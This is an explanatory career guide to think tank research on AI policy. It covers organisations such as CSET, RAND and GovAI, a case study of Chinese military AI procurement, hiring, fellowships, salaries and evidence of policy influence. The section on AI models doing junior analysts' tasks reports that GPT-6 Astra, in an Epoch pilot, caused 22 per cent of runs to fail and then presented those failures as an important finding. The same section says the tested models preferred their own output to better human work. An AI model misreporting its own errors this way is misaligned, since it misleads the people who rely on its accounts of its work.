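# Think tank research as a career in AI governance and policy

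## What do think tank researchers who work on AI policy do?

A think tank is an organisation outside government that researches public policy to influence it. Its staff write reports, brief officials, testify to legislatures and talk to reporters. Washington alone has more than a hundred think tanks, from institutes that resemble university departments to groups that exist to push a single cause. Think tank researchers can spend months on one question, which the officials they write for rarely have time to do.

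AI is a relatively new subject for think tanks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019, when AI policy was still a niche subject. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first Washington think tank to work entirely on security and emerging technology. Its researchers started on export controls, data protection and cybersecurity before most policymakers were thinking about AI. *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that government then needed expertise, CSET staff testified to Congress on hardware export controls, and the centre's founding director went on to advise the president on technology and national security.

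Think tank researchers now work on many more questions about AI, including how governments should regulate the most capable models, which tests developers should have to run before release, and who should be allowed to buy AI chips. Some researchers design policies, while others assess whether a policy could pass and whether anyone could enforce it. Others do technical work, such as studying how to protect a model's files from theft, or forecast how fast the technology will advance.

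### Three models and seven organisations

People who study American think tanks usually sort them into three models. In a "university without students", individual researchers or teams set their own agendas and raise their own money from foundations, companies and sometimes governments. This is the oldest model, and many of the staff have doctorates. A contract research tank depends on work that clients, often government departments, commission and pay for, and the clients' questions tend to be narrow. Staff at an advocacy tank may do careful research, but they do it to support policies the organisation already favours, and they spend much of their effort pressing the case in private. American law limits how much lobbying a charity may do, so some advocacy tanks, including the Heritage Foundation on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left, have a sister organisation that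 can lobby more freely.

Real organisations don't fit neatly into these categories. RAND, which grew out of a military research project in the 1940s, is the standard example of a contract researcher, but philanthropists also fund some of its AI work. CSET is part of a university, but its leadership sets a common agenda. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wants to keep well away from advocacy. Its *Head of US Policy*, an advertisement for a senior post, asks for people interested in informing decisions, "not advocating for predetermined conclusions". This is an aspiration, though, and most think tanks would endorse it.

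Seven organisations give an idea of the range.

| Organisation | Founded | Base | Main audience | Typical AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019 | Washington, at Georgetown University | US national security officials, Congress | Data-heavy reports, public data tools |
| RAND | 1948 | Santa Monica, with offices elsewhere | Government clients, above all in US defence | Long reports on AI security, governance and effects on society |
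| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2007 | Washington | US defence and foreign policy officials | Reports, commentary and events on technology and security |
| Institute for Progress (IFP) | 2022 | Washington | Congress, federal agencies | Short, specific proposals on science and technology |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | Around 2019 | London | UK government | Advice on extreme risks, including those from AI |
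| GovAI | 2016, at Yale | London and Washington | Decision-makers in government and industry | Published research, private analysis, fellowships |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | 2023 | Washington | US national security policymakers | Reports on computing power and international strategy |

Think tanks vary widely in size. RAND employs well over a thousand people, who work on subjects from schools to nuclear weapons. CSET's *Our Team* page listed 56 names in July 2026, including seven non-resident fellows or affiliates, titles that usually come with little or no pay and often little involvement. GovAI had six researchers on US policy when it advertised for someone to lead them, and it hoped to expand the team to dozens. It also trains more than 100 people a year through its full-time fellowship, a fixed-term funded post.

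A few recent publications show how much the work varies. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is a long technical study of how attackers might steal a trained model, and it sets out five levels of security for stopping them. GovAI's *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes shared technical systems, such as ways to tie an agent's actions to a responsible person. IAPS's *AI Agent Governance* (2025) is a field guide to a related topic for policy readers. In 2024, CLTR urged the British government to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) collects proposals for projects that would speed up science with AI or strengthen defences against its misuse. CNAS's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025) is a short commentary, first published in the online journal *Just Security*, on how export controls are turning from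 a narrow security tool into an instrument of trade policy.

### Products

Reports are the product outsiders see, but often the one that the fewest officials read in full, so researchers also present the same material in policy memos and briefings. A policy memo is a page or two long, recommends a decision to a particular official or office, and may never become public. In a briefing, the researcher explains the findings in person to officials or congressional staff and takes their questions, which are often about something the report did not cover. GovAI's advertisement mentions "non-public analysis" that its researchers produce when policymakers ask for it, so its website shows only part of their output.

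Testimony is rarer and more formal. A committee invites a witness, who submits a written statement, speaks for a few minutes and answers members' questions. In 2025 Helen Toner of CSET testified to a House subcommittee about how trade secret protection affects American AI development. Her colleague William Hannas testified to a Senate committee about Chinese technology transfer.

Some think tank researchers build datasets, which last longer than most reports. CSET maintains a public Map of Science, which groups research papers into clusters, and a Supply Chain Explorer, which shows where China has gained ground in making semiconductors and where the United States still leads. Its researchers also answered a formal request from the Trump administration for views on high-skilled immigration. In the summer of 2025, they held a closed workshop on whether AI could automate AI research. The experts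 disagreed strongly, and CSET identified where they agreed, where they really differed and what data might resolve their differences.

### Who does which part

Think tank researchers work at roughly three levels of seniority. A research assistant compiles data and reviews the literature for a more senior colleague. An analyst or fellow leads projects, signs the reports and gives the briefings. A programme director decides what the team will study and raises the money for it.

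Much junior work is administrative. The Council on Foreign Relations, a large American foreign policy think tank, once advertised for a research associate who would also schedule a senior fellow's appointments, handle phone calls, book travel, track monthly budgets, post on social media and prepare event invitations. At some think tanks, assistants draft articles that appear under a senior scholar's name, which leaves them without published work to show their next employer. At others, junior staff publish under their own names early on. Applicants can usually tell which practice a think tank follows by checking whose names are on its reports.

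As researchers become more senior, they spend more time raising funds, speaking at events and taking calls from journalists, and a director may hardly write at all. GovAI's head of US policy, whose listed duties do not include writing reports, is expected to set a research strategy, advise researchers on their priorities, recruit and supervise staff, build relationships with policymakers in Washington, maintain the quality of the work, and help departing staff find good jobs elsewhere.

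CSET's staff list had 49 people in July 2026, excluding non-residents and affiliates. About a quarter worked in communications, editing, translation, finance, personnel or administration, and others were software engineers and data scientists. Eight people were senior research analysts, one was a research analyst, and nobody was a research assistant. One staff list is thin evidence about a whole sector, but it fits a common complaint among people looking for a first job that think tanks have few of the posts they imagine.

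### One agenda or many programmes

Some large think tanks are collections of programmes under one name. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington has dozens, including three separate teams on China, which sometimes work together and sometimes compete for the same money. At such think tanks, the programme director matters more than the institution, because the director chooses the topics, raises the funds and sets the tone. An analyst may hardly know colleagues in other programmes who study the same country, and a friend's good or bad experience in one programme is weak evidence of what another is like.

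At CSET, by contrast, leadership approves research proposals for the whole centre, and staff work across seven teams covering military applications, cybersecurity, biotechnology, governance, the workforce, data and China's technology programmes. An analyst there has less freedom to pursue her own interests, but she can call on data scientists and a translation manager whom a programme of four people could not afford, and she does not have to win a grant before starting.

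GovAI seems to give researchers more say over what they study than RAND does. Its managers give "strategic input" on each researcher's plans and help researchers settle on a direction. At RAND, the client often sets the question from the start, but commissioned work must still go through peer review before publication.

### From contract notices to Congress

CSET's best-known study of 2025 shows what a central agenda makes possible. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) asked who sells AI to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese armed forces. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. The question matters in Washington because many American sanctions and export controls rely on lists of named organisations, which leave out suppliers that nobody has noticed.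 CSET's *Military-Civil Fusion* page describes a similar earlier study of nearly 350 contracts from 2020.

This time the researchers had far more data. They gathered the contract award notices that the PLA published from January 2023 to December 2024 and searched them for Chinese keywords that might point to AI. They then classified each candidate twice, once by applying a longer set of keywords to the project's title and once with a small OpenAI language model given the study's definition of "AI-related". When the two methods disagreed, a person read the notice and decided. That left 2,857 notices. The researchers used the same model to extract the winner, the other bidders and the price, and checked a portion by hand.

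The team then began the slower work of searching company websites and business registrations for the founding dates, headquarters and owners of the 439 organisations that had won at least two contracts. It credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, which reduced the number to 338. It then classified each one as a state-owned enterprise, a research institution or a "nontraditional vendor", meaning a company that does not report state ownership.

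The old defence industry still leads. Eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties, and the state-owned firms took $242.9 million in contracts with a published price, against $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors. But the nontraditional vendors were far more numerous, making up 243 of the 338 organisations, and they won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. The vast majority of the vendors and research institutions in the data faced no American sanctions.

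McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that public notices leave out everything classified, and that the contracts with a listed price add up to $535.5 million, a small fraction of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. Their definition of AI is broad and includes data collection and any hardware that "may incorporate" AI. Their category of nontraditional vendor is even less reliable because it depends on what companies choose to disclose, and they write that many of these firms almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state. The most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech recognition company under American trade restrictions since 2019, until a sale in 2021 that left iFlytek executives among the ultimate owners. It is hard to call such a firm an outsider to the Chinese security state. The finding that smaller,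 younger companies win many contracts still holds, but the claim that private enterprise has broken into Chinese defence procurement should be made more cautiously.

About eighteen people contributed to the report. Besides the three authors, the acknowledgements thank seven colleagues for comments and help, two people for research contributions, three reviewers (one anonymous, another who wrote a book on China's defence technology that the study cites), a fact-checker, an editor and a designer. That is more checking than most policy writing gets, but it didn't catch every error. The report puts the growth in notices between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024 at 16 per cent, but its own figures, 1,039 and 1,249, give 20 per cent.

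CSET then publicized the results, giving the story to the *Wall Street Journal* as an exclusive. In that article, Sam Bresnick worried about how Washington might use the findings: "There's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy" (CSET, *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*). Defense One (2025) highlighted individual products, including a drone that it compared to the American Reaper and that was one of the first known cases of a company not owned by the state supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

 

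On 7 October 2025 CSET held a conference in Washington, *China's AI Leap*, built partly around the study. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, gave the keynote. The same day, *Foreign Policy* published an essay by McFaul and Bresnick that used firmer language than the report. The report concluded that Beijing's efforts "may be yielding results", and its summary said it was unclear whether the fusion policy had caused the trends. The essay said the data left "little doubt" that fusion had become a reality.

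CSET says in its annual report that the study informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China. There is some public evidence for this, but not much. On 3 December the same two authors argued in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, against relaxing the controls on advanced chips, as CSET's *China wants an AI-powered military built with Nvidia chips* (2025) notes. Days later President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Seven senators objected in a letter to the commerce secretary on 12 December, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). A footnote in the letter cites the piece in *The Hill* to support the statement that China wants the chips for military and cyber operations, but the letter does not cite the study on which the piece was based. Moolenaar wrote to the commerce secretary in January 2026 about Nvidia and China's military. His letter, from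 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), also draws on Chinese procurement records, but it takes them from the work of a rival think tank, the Jamestown Foundation.

After studying contracts the PLA had awarded, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of its requests for proposals in *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026). The requests reveal more about what the PLA wants to buy than the contracts do. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee scheduled a package of chip bills for 22 April, McFaul and Bresnick summarized the procurement evidence in a blog post, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

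## Who is suited to the work, and how do people get in?

80,000 Hours' career review *Think tank research*, first published in 2015, is by its own description a "shallow investigation". It draws on published sources and interviews with three think tank employees, two junior and one senior. It mostly considers people aged 21 to 35 who would stay for two to five years.

80,000 Hours concluded that different think tank posts suit different people. Some need the quantitative ability of a good academic, and some need years of experience in one policy area. In others the analyst mainly explains other people's research, so clear writing and social skills matter more. Many think tanks have fewer than 20 staff and can make good use of all-rounders. 80,000 Hours estimated that people typically work 40 to 60 hours a week and earn a little more than in academic jobs but far less than in the private sector.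 Graduates can get entry-level jobs, but so many people want them that applicants often need something extra, such as a publication or a personal recommendation. Graduates who get in may find it hard to rise far without leaving at some point.

Most of this still seems right, but the details are out of date. The page cites a 2018 ranking and mentions Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that took that name in November 2025, so somebody has edited it since 2015. The pay figures are much older. The page puts starting salaries for junior staff at $35,000 in the US and £25,000 in the UK, and its figure for senior fellows at the Cato Institute dates from 2012. The list of think tanks doing long-term work on AI includes CNAS and GovAI but not CSET, IFP, CLTR or IAPS, all of which opened after the review first came out. RAND appears only among think tanks concerned with nearer-term issues.

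The newer 80,000 Hours guide to AI policy research, labelled an "in-depth investigation", has a better list of organisations. It recommends CSET, RAND, CLTR, IAPS and GovAI, but it mentions CNAS only as a source of reports and doesn't mention IFP. It gives no pay figures. Because it also covers research jobs in government and at AI companies, it has less on daily life in a think tank than the older review.

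The two also differ on how to prepare. In 2015 the advice was to get a relevant degree, do internships and meet people at think tank events. Now 80,000 Hours ranks research experience above every other qualification and suggests getting some by writing an analysis of an AI policy question, posting it on a blog and asking people whose judgement you respect what they think. Someone who feels stuck and has had no encouragement after a month or so should stop working alone. Getting stuck this way is weak evidence against a research career, since many researchers need a mentor and colleagues to do good work. But a person who can only be productive in a close team will probably dislike most research jobs.

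Temperament matters too. Think tank researchers write for busy people who want to know what to do, which may frustrate someone whose favourite part of research is getting an obscure historical detail right. Someone who wants to run a programme may find the work too academic and be happier in government.

### What employers look for

When asked what they want in a junior or mid-level applicant, think tank staff mention writing most. Many applicants submit a university essay as their writing sample, which is usually a mistake because it was written for a professor. A good sample looks like something the team might publish. For a team working on export controls, that could be a few pages that use public trade data to judge whether a particular rule is working and then recommend a change. Such a piece would show research, data analysis and writing skills. People with more experience can try to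 publish in *Lawfare* or *War on the Rocks*, two online outlets that cover national security.

Some employers also set a timed writing test. According to Ogar's *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)* (2026), the Horizon Fellowship, which places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks in Washington, asks for answers of at most 100 words each. The later stages are interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026).

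Judgement is harder to show on paper. Researchers have to pick important questions they can make progress on, then reach conclusions from incomplete information. The CSET team that studied Chinese military contracts had to decide what counted as AI and how much to infer when a company reported no state ownership, and more data would not have settled either question.

Hiring managers also consider whether they would send the applicant to a meeting with officials. An expert who can't explain a finding aloud is of limited use to a think tank, however good their written report is. Almost every post involves some project management, so experience running events or coordinating several authors helps.

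Some work, such as studying the security of AI models, requires technical knowledge, but much of the rest does not. Technical knowledge still makes an applicant stand out, because Washington has many political science graduates and far fewer computer scientists who can write a clear memo. Data skills are also in demand, including the ability to make an argument with a chart or an interactive page.

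### Master's degrees and doctorates

The value of a doctorate depends partly on the age of the think tank. In *The Ideas Industry* (2017), the political scientist Daniel Drezner reported that, in a sample of think tanks, 53 per cent of scholars held PhDs at those founded before 1960, 23 per cent at those founded between 1960 and 1980, and 13 per cent at those founded later. Apart from RAND, all seven organisations belong to the youngest group, although several opened after he wrote.

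A master's degree is the more useful credential for most applicants. Even entry-level jobs increasingly go to people who already have one, and foreign policy think tanks often expect it. Policy schools in Washington teach many classes in the evening, so students can work or intern at a think tank during the day. Much of the degree's value comes from the school's contacts.

A PhD is worthwhile for people who want to keep an academic career open or hope to lead research at one of the older think tanks. For other people, a master's degree and several years in policy or government may be enough, since employers often accept them as equivalent. The time a PhD takes is a particular problem in AI policy. A student who began a doctorate when CSET opened in 2019 would have finished around 2024 or 2025, after Congress had called CSET's researchers to testify.

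### AI models and the junior analyst's tasks

Junior analysts compile data, make charts and draft text, and AI models can now do some of this. In a round of tests in October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results as they would grade a colleague's (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

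In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The two models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of the tested models' output, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

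Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at a first attempt and miss the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

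AI could still reduce demand for junior analysts. Hong measured whether a model could finish a task alone, but a senior researcher may need only an hour to fix a draft that fails this test, and may then need an assistant less. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Hong and colleagues say that Epoch now partly automates that step. At CSET, a small language model helped sort thousands of Chinese contract notices that assistants might once have read one by one.

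But the results don't show that junior jobs are disappearing either. Mantell and Stewart announced openings in research, design, product and media in the same newsletter that described the test. Epoch did not test briefing an official or persuading a busy congressional aide to take a call. The most likely change is that junior analysts will spend less time compiling and more time checking. This could make the first job harder to learn, because people often learn to spot bad results by doing the routine work themselves. Any forecast should cover only a short period, since the best score rose by 17 points between October and November, though the two rounds may not be strictly comparable.

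### Fellows who bring a salary

Even strong applicants often fail to get a think tank job. One junior staff member in Washington recalled at least five rejections from the Center for Strategic and International Studies before getting an interview there. A think tank with hundreds of employees may advertise two or three dozen jobs at a time, but most are in administration, fundraising and communications or are entry-level research jobs.

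The usual obstacle to hiring for a programme director is money. Most directors have more ideas than staff, so a capable fellow whose salary comes from outside funding is attractive even when there is no vacancy. The fellow avoids competing with hundreds of applicants for one advertised job, and the director can take them on without first winning a grant. The host still has to supervise the fellow and find a desk. Office space, computer support and editing typically cost $5,000 to $35,000 a year, which careful applicants include in their funding requests. Some critics dislike the arrangement because it lets funders decide who works on policy.

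Horizon is the best-known fellowship of this kind for AI. It pays fellows for one to two years, and they must be eligible to work in the United States, according to the notice Rutgers posted for students. It does not require policy experience. Ogar lists its 2027 salaries, which are a useful check on the old figures from 80,000 Hours.

| Horizon level | Usual experience | Base salary for 2027 | Older US range for similar seniority |
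|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years of full-time work, no PhD | $78,000 | $35,000–50,000 |
| Fellow | At least 3 years of relevant work, or a PhD | $130,000 | $50,000–80,000 |
| Senior fellow | At least 12 years, with extensive leadership | $190,000 or more | $80,000–200,000 |

Fellows at every level also receive $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. American consumer prices have risen by roughly 40 per cent since 2015, which explains much of the gap at the junior level but less of it at the middle level. Horizon sets these salaries itself, so a fellow may earn more or less than colleagues in the same office.

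Most Horizon fellows start work nearly a year after applying. Applications for 2027 closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write memos, and then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In April and May they approach possible hosts, while Horizon provides introductions and interview practice. Most start work in the summer.

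Nearly all Horizon fellows find a host, and Ogar adds that most receive several offers. But these are people Horizon has already selected, and it selects few. Its 2025 cohort, the largest up to then, had 27 fellows, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. According to an account circulated by Binghamton University, over 90 per cent of alumni work full-time in policy or government. This is encouraging, but many people who can pass such a selection would have found policy jobs anyway.

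A fellowship may limit where recent graduates can work. In the 2026 round, Horizon's junior fellows could go only to think tanks, while others could also work in Congress or the executive branch, according to the call on the job board PCDN. Foreigners with the right to work in the United States face a similar limit in practice, because many federal jobs require citizenship.

The length of a placement matters as much as the pay. Think tanks generally want fellows to stay for at least six to twelve months, because newcomers need two or three months to learn the subject, the house style and the people in the field. Suppose a junior fellow on Horizon's salary stayed for nine months. The funder would spend $58,500 on salary and the host would get six or seven months of full work, so each of those months would cost $8,400 to $9,750 rather than $6,500. The fellow might spend three or four months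 researching and drafting one report, and another two on review and editing. That would leave about a month for briefings, during which the fellow would also be looking for the next job. If the report came out late, the fellow would be gone by the time officials called with questions. A six-month placement would allow only three or four months of full work, while a two-year one would allow at least 21.

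Other fellowships, such as those at GovAI, IAPS and RAND, take people directly into the organisation that runs them. These fellows don't have to find a host, but they see only one organisation from the inside. Most of the other fellowships that 80,000 Hours recommends, such as TechCongress, lead into government. Its list also includes the Presidential Management Fellowship, which is a poor option because President Trump ordered its termination in February 2025.

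People who can't commit to a year or two in Washington have smaller options. Horizon runs a virtual Career Accelerator from September to May, described in La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). The program can help a mid-career professional through a transition of three to twelve months, or fund a few months' internship for a final-year student who hasn't found a job. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, offers one on AI governance that takes six days full-time or longer part-time. 80,000 Hours notes that BlueDot's alumni have gone on to RAND, CSET, IAPS and GovAI. The course probably didn't get them those jobs by itself, but it is a low-commitment way to find out whether the subject holds one's interest.

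### Promotion and next jobs

Few people rise from research assistant to analyst to programme director at one think tank. Grants pay for particular projects, so a small programme can rarely promise several years' salary to a mid-level researcher, who costs more than an assistant but does not yet raise money. Directors usually arrive with long experience in government or policy. CSET lists no research assistants, so a newcomer would struggle to find an entry-level job there.

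Junior researchers tend to leave after two or three years. Many go to graduate school or a junior government job, and others move into party politics, lobbying or an industry they have studied. Some return later at a higher level. Senior staff have typically worked in at least two of these sectors, so leaving is often how people get promoted. Communications and operations staff have a clearer path to promotion within one organisation, though the junior ones also tend to leave after a few years.

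Most people leave think tanks, so the career capital they take with them (skills, contacts, credentials and reputation) matters a great deal. Researchers learn which office has the authority to make a decision, when in the budget cycle to raise an idea and who will object. Government agencies and companies' lobbying teams value this knowledge. In Washington, a few good papers can make someone a recognised expert surprisingly quickly, sometimes before they have mastered the subject.

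The most valuable contact is often a boss. A senior colleague who joins an administration may bring junior staff along or recommend them to others. Many people move from think tanks into government. Early in the Obama administration, more than 60 per cent of assistant secretaries at the State Department came from think tanks, and by January 2018 at least 66 current and former Heritage Foundation employees had joined the Trump administration. Working at a partisan think tank also carries a risk, since a Heritage employee may struggle to get a job in the administration when Democrats hold the White House.

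Much of this capital loses value abroad. A European who returns home after two years in Washington keeps the writing and research skills but has less use for congressional contacts or knowledge of American budget rules, unless the next job concerns transatlantic policy. Someone who expects to work in Britain will usually do better to start in London, where CLTR and GovAI both have offices.

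## Does the research change policy, and what does that cost in depth?

Think tanks can't make rules or spend public money, so their researchers influence policy by advising officials in private, taking government jobs, or arguing in public until an idea that once seemed odd starts to seem normal.

Private advice usually has to be specific. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)*, a guide for people considering such work, describes the task as connecting a broad idea to something a particular authority can carry out. An official who agrees that China should not get the best AI chips still needs to know which chips to restrict, under which law, and how to catch smugglers. Getting a meeting with officials is also hard. Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, cites a count of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these,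 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

Researchers who join a government can put their own proposals into effect. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to Bill Clinton, typically had fewer than ten scholars. But *Devaluing the Think Tank* (Troy, 2012) reports that several people from the institute and its parent organisation went to work for Clinton, and that he adopted the institute's ideas for the AmeriCorps service programme and for modernising the bureaucracy.

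Public argument reaches more people, but much of the effect of policy journalism probably comes from the handful of policymakers who read a piece. In the Horizon Institute for Public Service interview *How to shape policy from outside government*, Todd Moss, a former State Department official who now runs a think tank on energy poverty, suggests that job applicants ask an interviewer what a recent op-ed was supposed to achieve. He says some interviewers can name the Senate office that called afterwards, while others treat publication as the goal.

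Timing affects whether research changes policy. A policy window is a short period in which a proposal that was stuck can be adopted. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* gives the example of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A think tank may also choose to miss a window. In 1971 the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) sent congressional offices a study of a proposed supersonic aircraft a few days after the Senate had voted, 51 to 46, not to fund it. AEI's president explained that it hadn't wanted to affect the vote. Troy writes that this frustrated two congressional aides so much that they set about creating the Heritage Foundation, which opened in 1973.

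### Why credit is hard to assign

The political scientist Donald Abelson compared American and Canadian think tanks in *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002). He counted their press citations and appearances before legislative committees, and followed their part in particular debates. These counts measure how much attention think tanks get, but a much-quoted expert may have changed nobody's mind. Abelson thought it more useful to ask when, and at which stage of a decision, a think tank has influence than how much it has overall.

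Heritage prepared more than 2,000 recommendations for the incoming Reagan administration, which by Troy's account had adopted over 60 per cent of them by the end of its second term. That figure mostly measures agreement rather than influence, because a conservative president would have done many of these things anyway. Reagan, for example, had campaigned for tax cuts before Heritage finished its list.

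Policies also tend to result from the work of many groups. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk whom Segerie quotes, says that recent successes in AI policy took years of half-visible work, and that officials were persuaded partly because several groups independently told them the same thing. If so, it may be impossible to say which group deserves the credit.

Some influence leaves no record. One Washington think tank researcher guessed that more than half of their impact had come from talking officials out of bad ideas. Moss prefers policymakers to feel that a change is theirs, and he warns that an outsider who takes credit in public can permanently lose the relationship. But think tanks have to show donors results, which gives them a reason to overstate their influence. Nobody seems to have a convincing estimate of the average effect of think tank work. Even a randomised experiment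 might not provide one, because the work varies so much that an average would be a poor guide to any particular job or project.

### CSET and the chip controls

CSET's work on AI chips is probably the best-known success in AI policy research. In its annual report, CSET calls its early paper "seminal" and points out that it appeared a year before chip supply problems reached the front pages. In that paper, published in April 2020, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained why large AI systems need the most advanced chips. They also noted that the companies able to make those chips were concentrated in the United States and a few allied countries, which gave Washington an opportunity to use export controls.

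Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the White House in March 2021 to work on technology and national security. Khan moved to the National Security Council. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

There isn't enough evidence to conclude that CSET's research caused the controls. Matheny left the White House to run RAND in July 2022, three months before the rule came out. He had also led the intelligence agencies' research arm before he founded CSET, so he might well have got the White House job without CSET. The government was already moving toward such controls. The first Trump administration had blacklisted Huawei and other Chinese firms, and had pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

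The details of the proposals are better evidence than the order of events. In another paper from April 2020, *Maintaining China's dependence on democracies for advanced computer chips*, Khan and his colleague Carrick Flynn proposed denying China the equipment to make advanced chips, so that it would have to keep buying them abroad. Governments could then refuse sales to particular users, such as the military. The 2022 rule matched about half of this proposal by restricting the equipment, but went well beyond the other half by cutting off the whole country from the best AI chips.

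80,000 Hours gives two different accounts of the chip controls. Its guide to AI policy research presents CSET as a think tank that had the right expertise when government needed it. Its guide to American AI policy institutions describes the controls as a series of decisions by presidents and doesn't mention a think tank. Both accounts could be true. Most plausibly, CSET supplied people and analysis to officials who already wanted to act, and perhaps helped them act sooner or more precisely. Drafts of the rule, or testimony from the people who wrote it, could show how much difference CSET made.

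A CSET researcher made a more careful claim about the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, saying that parts of it looked promising "in terms of recommendations that we previously made to the government". The researcher claimed only that the plan overlapped with CSET's recommendations. IFP, RAND and CLTR all publish proposals that governments might have used in 2025 or 2026, but it is hard to find a case from any of them that is better documented than CSET's.

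### How an idea on a napkin became a federal agency

A well-documented case has to come from outside AI. Moss and Ben Leo, colleagues at the Center for Global Development (CGD), a Washington think tank, spent most of a decade campaigning for a new American agency to support private investment in poor countries. Moss described the campaign in CGD's *How Might Think Tanks Make Real Things Happen?* (2020).

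The proposal began in 2011 as a wish list on a napkin and grew to three pages. The existing agency, the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), could offer only loans and political risk insurance, and members of both parties had tried to abolish it. Moss and Leo wanted to replace it with something bigger. At their first meeting with Bob Corker, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, he stood up and told them it was a terrible idea. They came back with answers to his objections. By the third conversation his staffer was suggesting improvements, and Corker eventually became the bill's lead sponsor.

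Some critics called OPIC corporate welfare, and Moss and Leo had no data to test the charge. So Leo and a research assistant gathered public information on nearly 1,500 OPIC projects over 15 years and concluded that the charge was wrong. Advocates who test their own proposal deserve some suspicion, but Moss and Leo had at least presented evidence. They also dropped parts of the plan that would have made it harder to pass.

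In early 2017 the project seemed to have failed. The new Trump administration proposed closing OPIC, and Moss expected to wait at least four years. But the project became viable again when the administration began looking for ways to respond to China's huge investments in foreign infrastructure. Moss and Leo had already begun telling conservatives that the agency would help America compete. Congress passed the bill in October 2018, attached to an aviation law, and the US International Development Finance Corporation opened in early 2020 with a $60 billion credit line.

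Moss is unusually frank about how many other people were involved. Researchers at two other think tanks testified for the idea, former OPIC officials worked on it behind the scenes, and the ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group, sent supporters to more than 200 congressional offices. He also gives a lot of credit to luck. But Moss and Leo later learned that the people drafting the bill had used their 35-page paper from 2015 as an initial skeleton, a link between research and law that CSET's story lacks. This is Moss's own account, but readers can check it by comparing the paper with the law.

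### Short memos and deep research

In his interview with Horizon Institute for Public Service, Moss says most of his policy work now consists of short memos that he never publishes. At CGD he had produced papers full of statistical tables, but at the State Department he never saw one, only summaries of a page or less. So he gave up that kind of research when he returned to CGD, and he now thinks translating existing work for officials is often more valuable than producing more. He relies on others for subject expertise. He works on nuclear power, for example, but says he knows nothing about nuclear engineering, so he calls people who do.

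Moss's own biggest success suggests that this understates the value of research. Besides the 35-page blueprint, he and Leo published four analytical papers and at least 17 blog posts, and testified before Congress five times. The private conversations with Corker mattered, but somebody had to work out the answers to his objections. Moss could also draw on decades of research in development economics, whereas there was much less research on AI chips when CSET opened in 2019.

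Troy of the Hudson Institute, a former deputy health secretary, worries that think tanks are neglecting original research. He argues that many newer ones mainly help politicians defend what they already believe. In 2008 the Center for American Progress spent about 40 per cent of its resources on communications and outreach, and it had roughly as many full-time bloggers as the Progressive Policy Institute had scholars. Troy cites the political scientist Andrew Rich, who found that think tanks' obvious politics and pursuit of publicity had made officials trust experts less. If so, shallow work at some think tanks makes officials less likely to listen to careful researchers elsewhere. Education Next's *The Death of the Think Tank, R.I.P* makes a similar complaint about Brookings after Brookings removed an education scholar known for championing randomised trials, though one personnel decision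 is weak evidence of a trend.

The figures Drezner cites, which show that newer think tanks have far fewer scholars with PhDs, originally come from Troy's essay. Troy admits that a PhD is "an imperfect measure". The figures are a snapshot from around 2011, so they can't show that any particular think tank became shallower. A doctorate also doesn't guarantee depth, and CSET's study of Chinese military contracts depended on data skills and knowledge of Chinese, which people can acquire without one.

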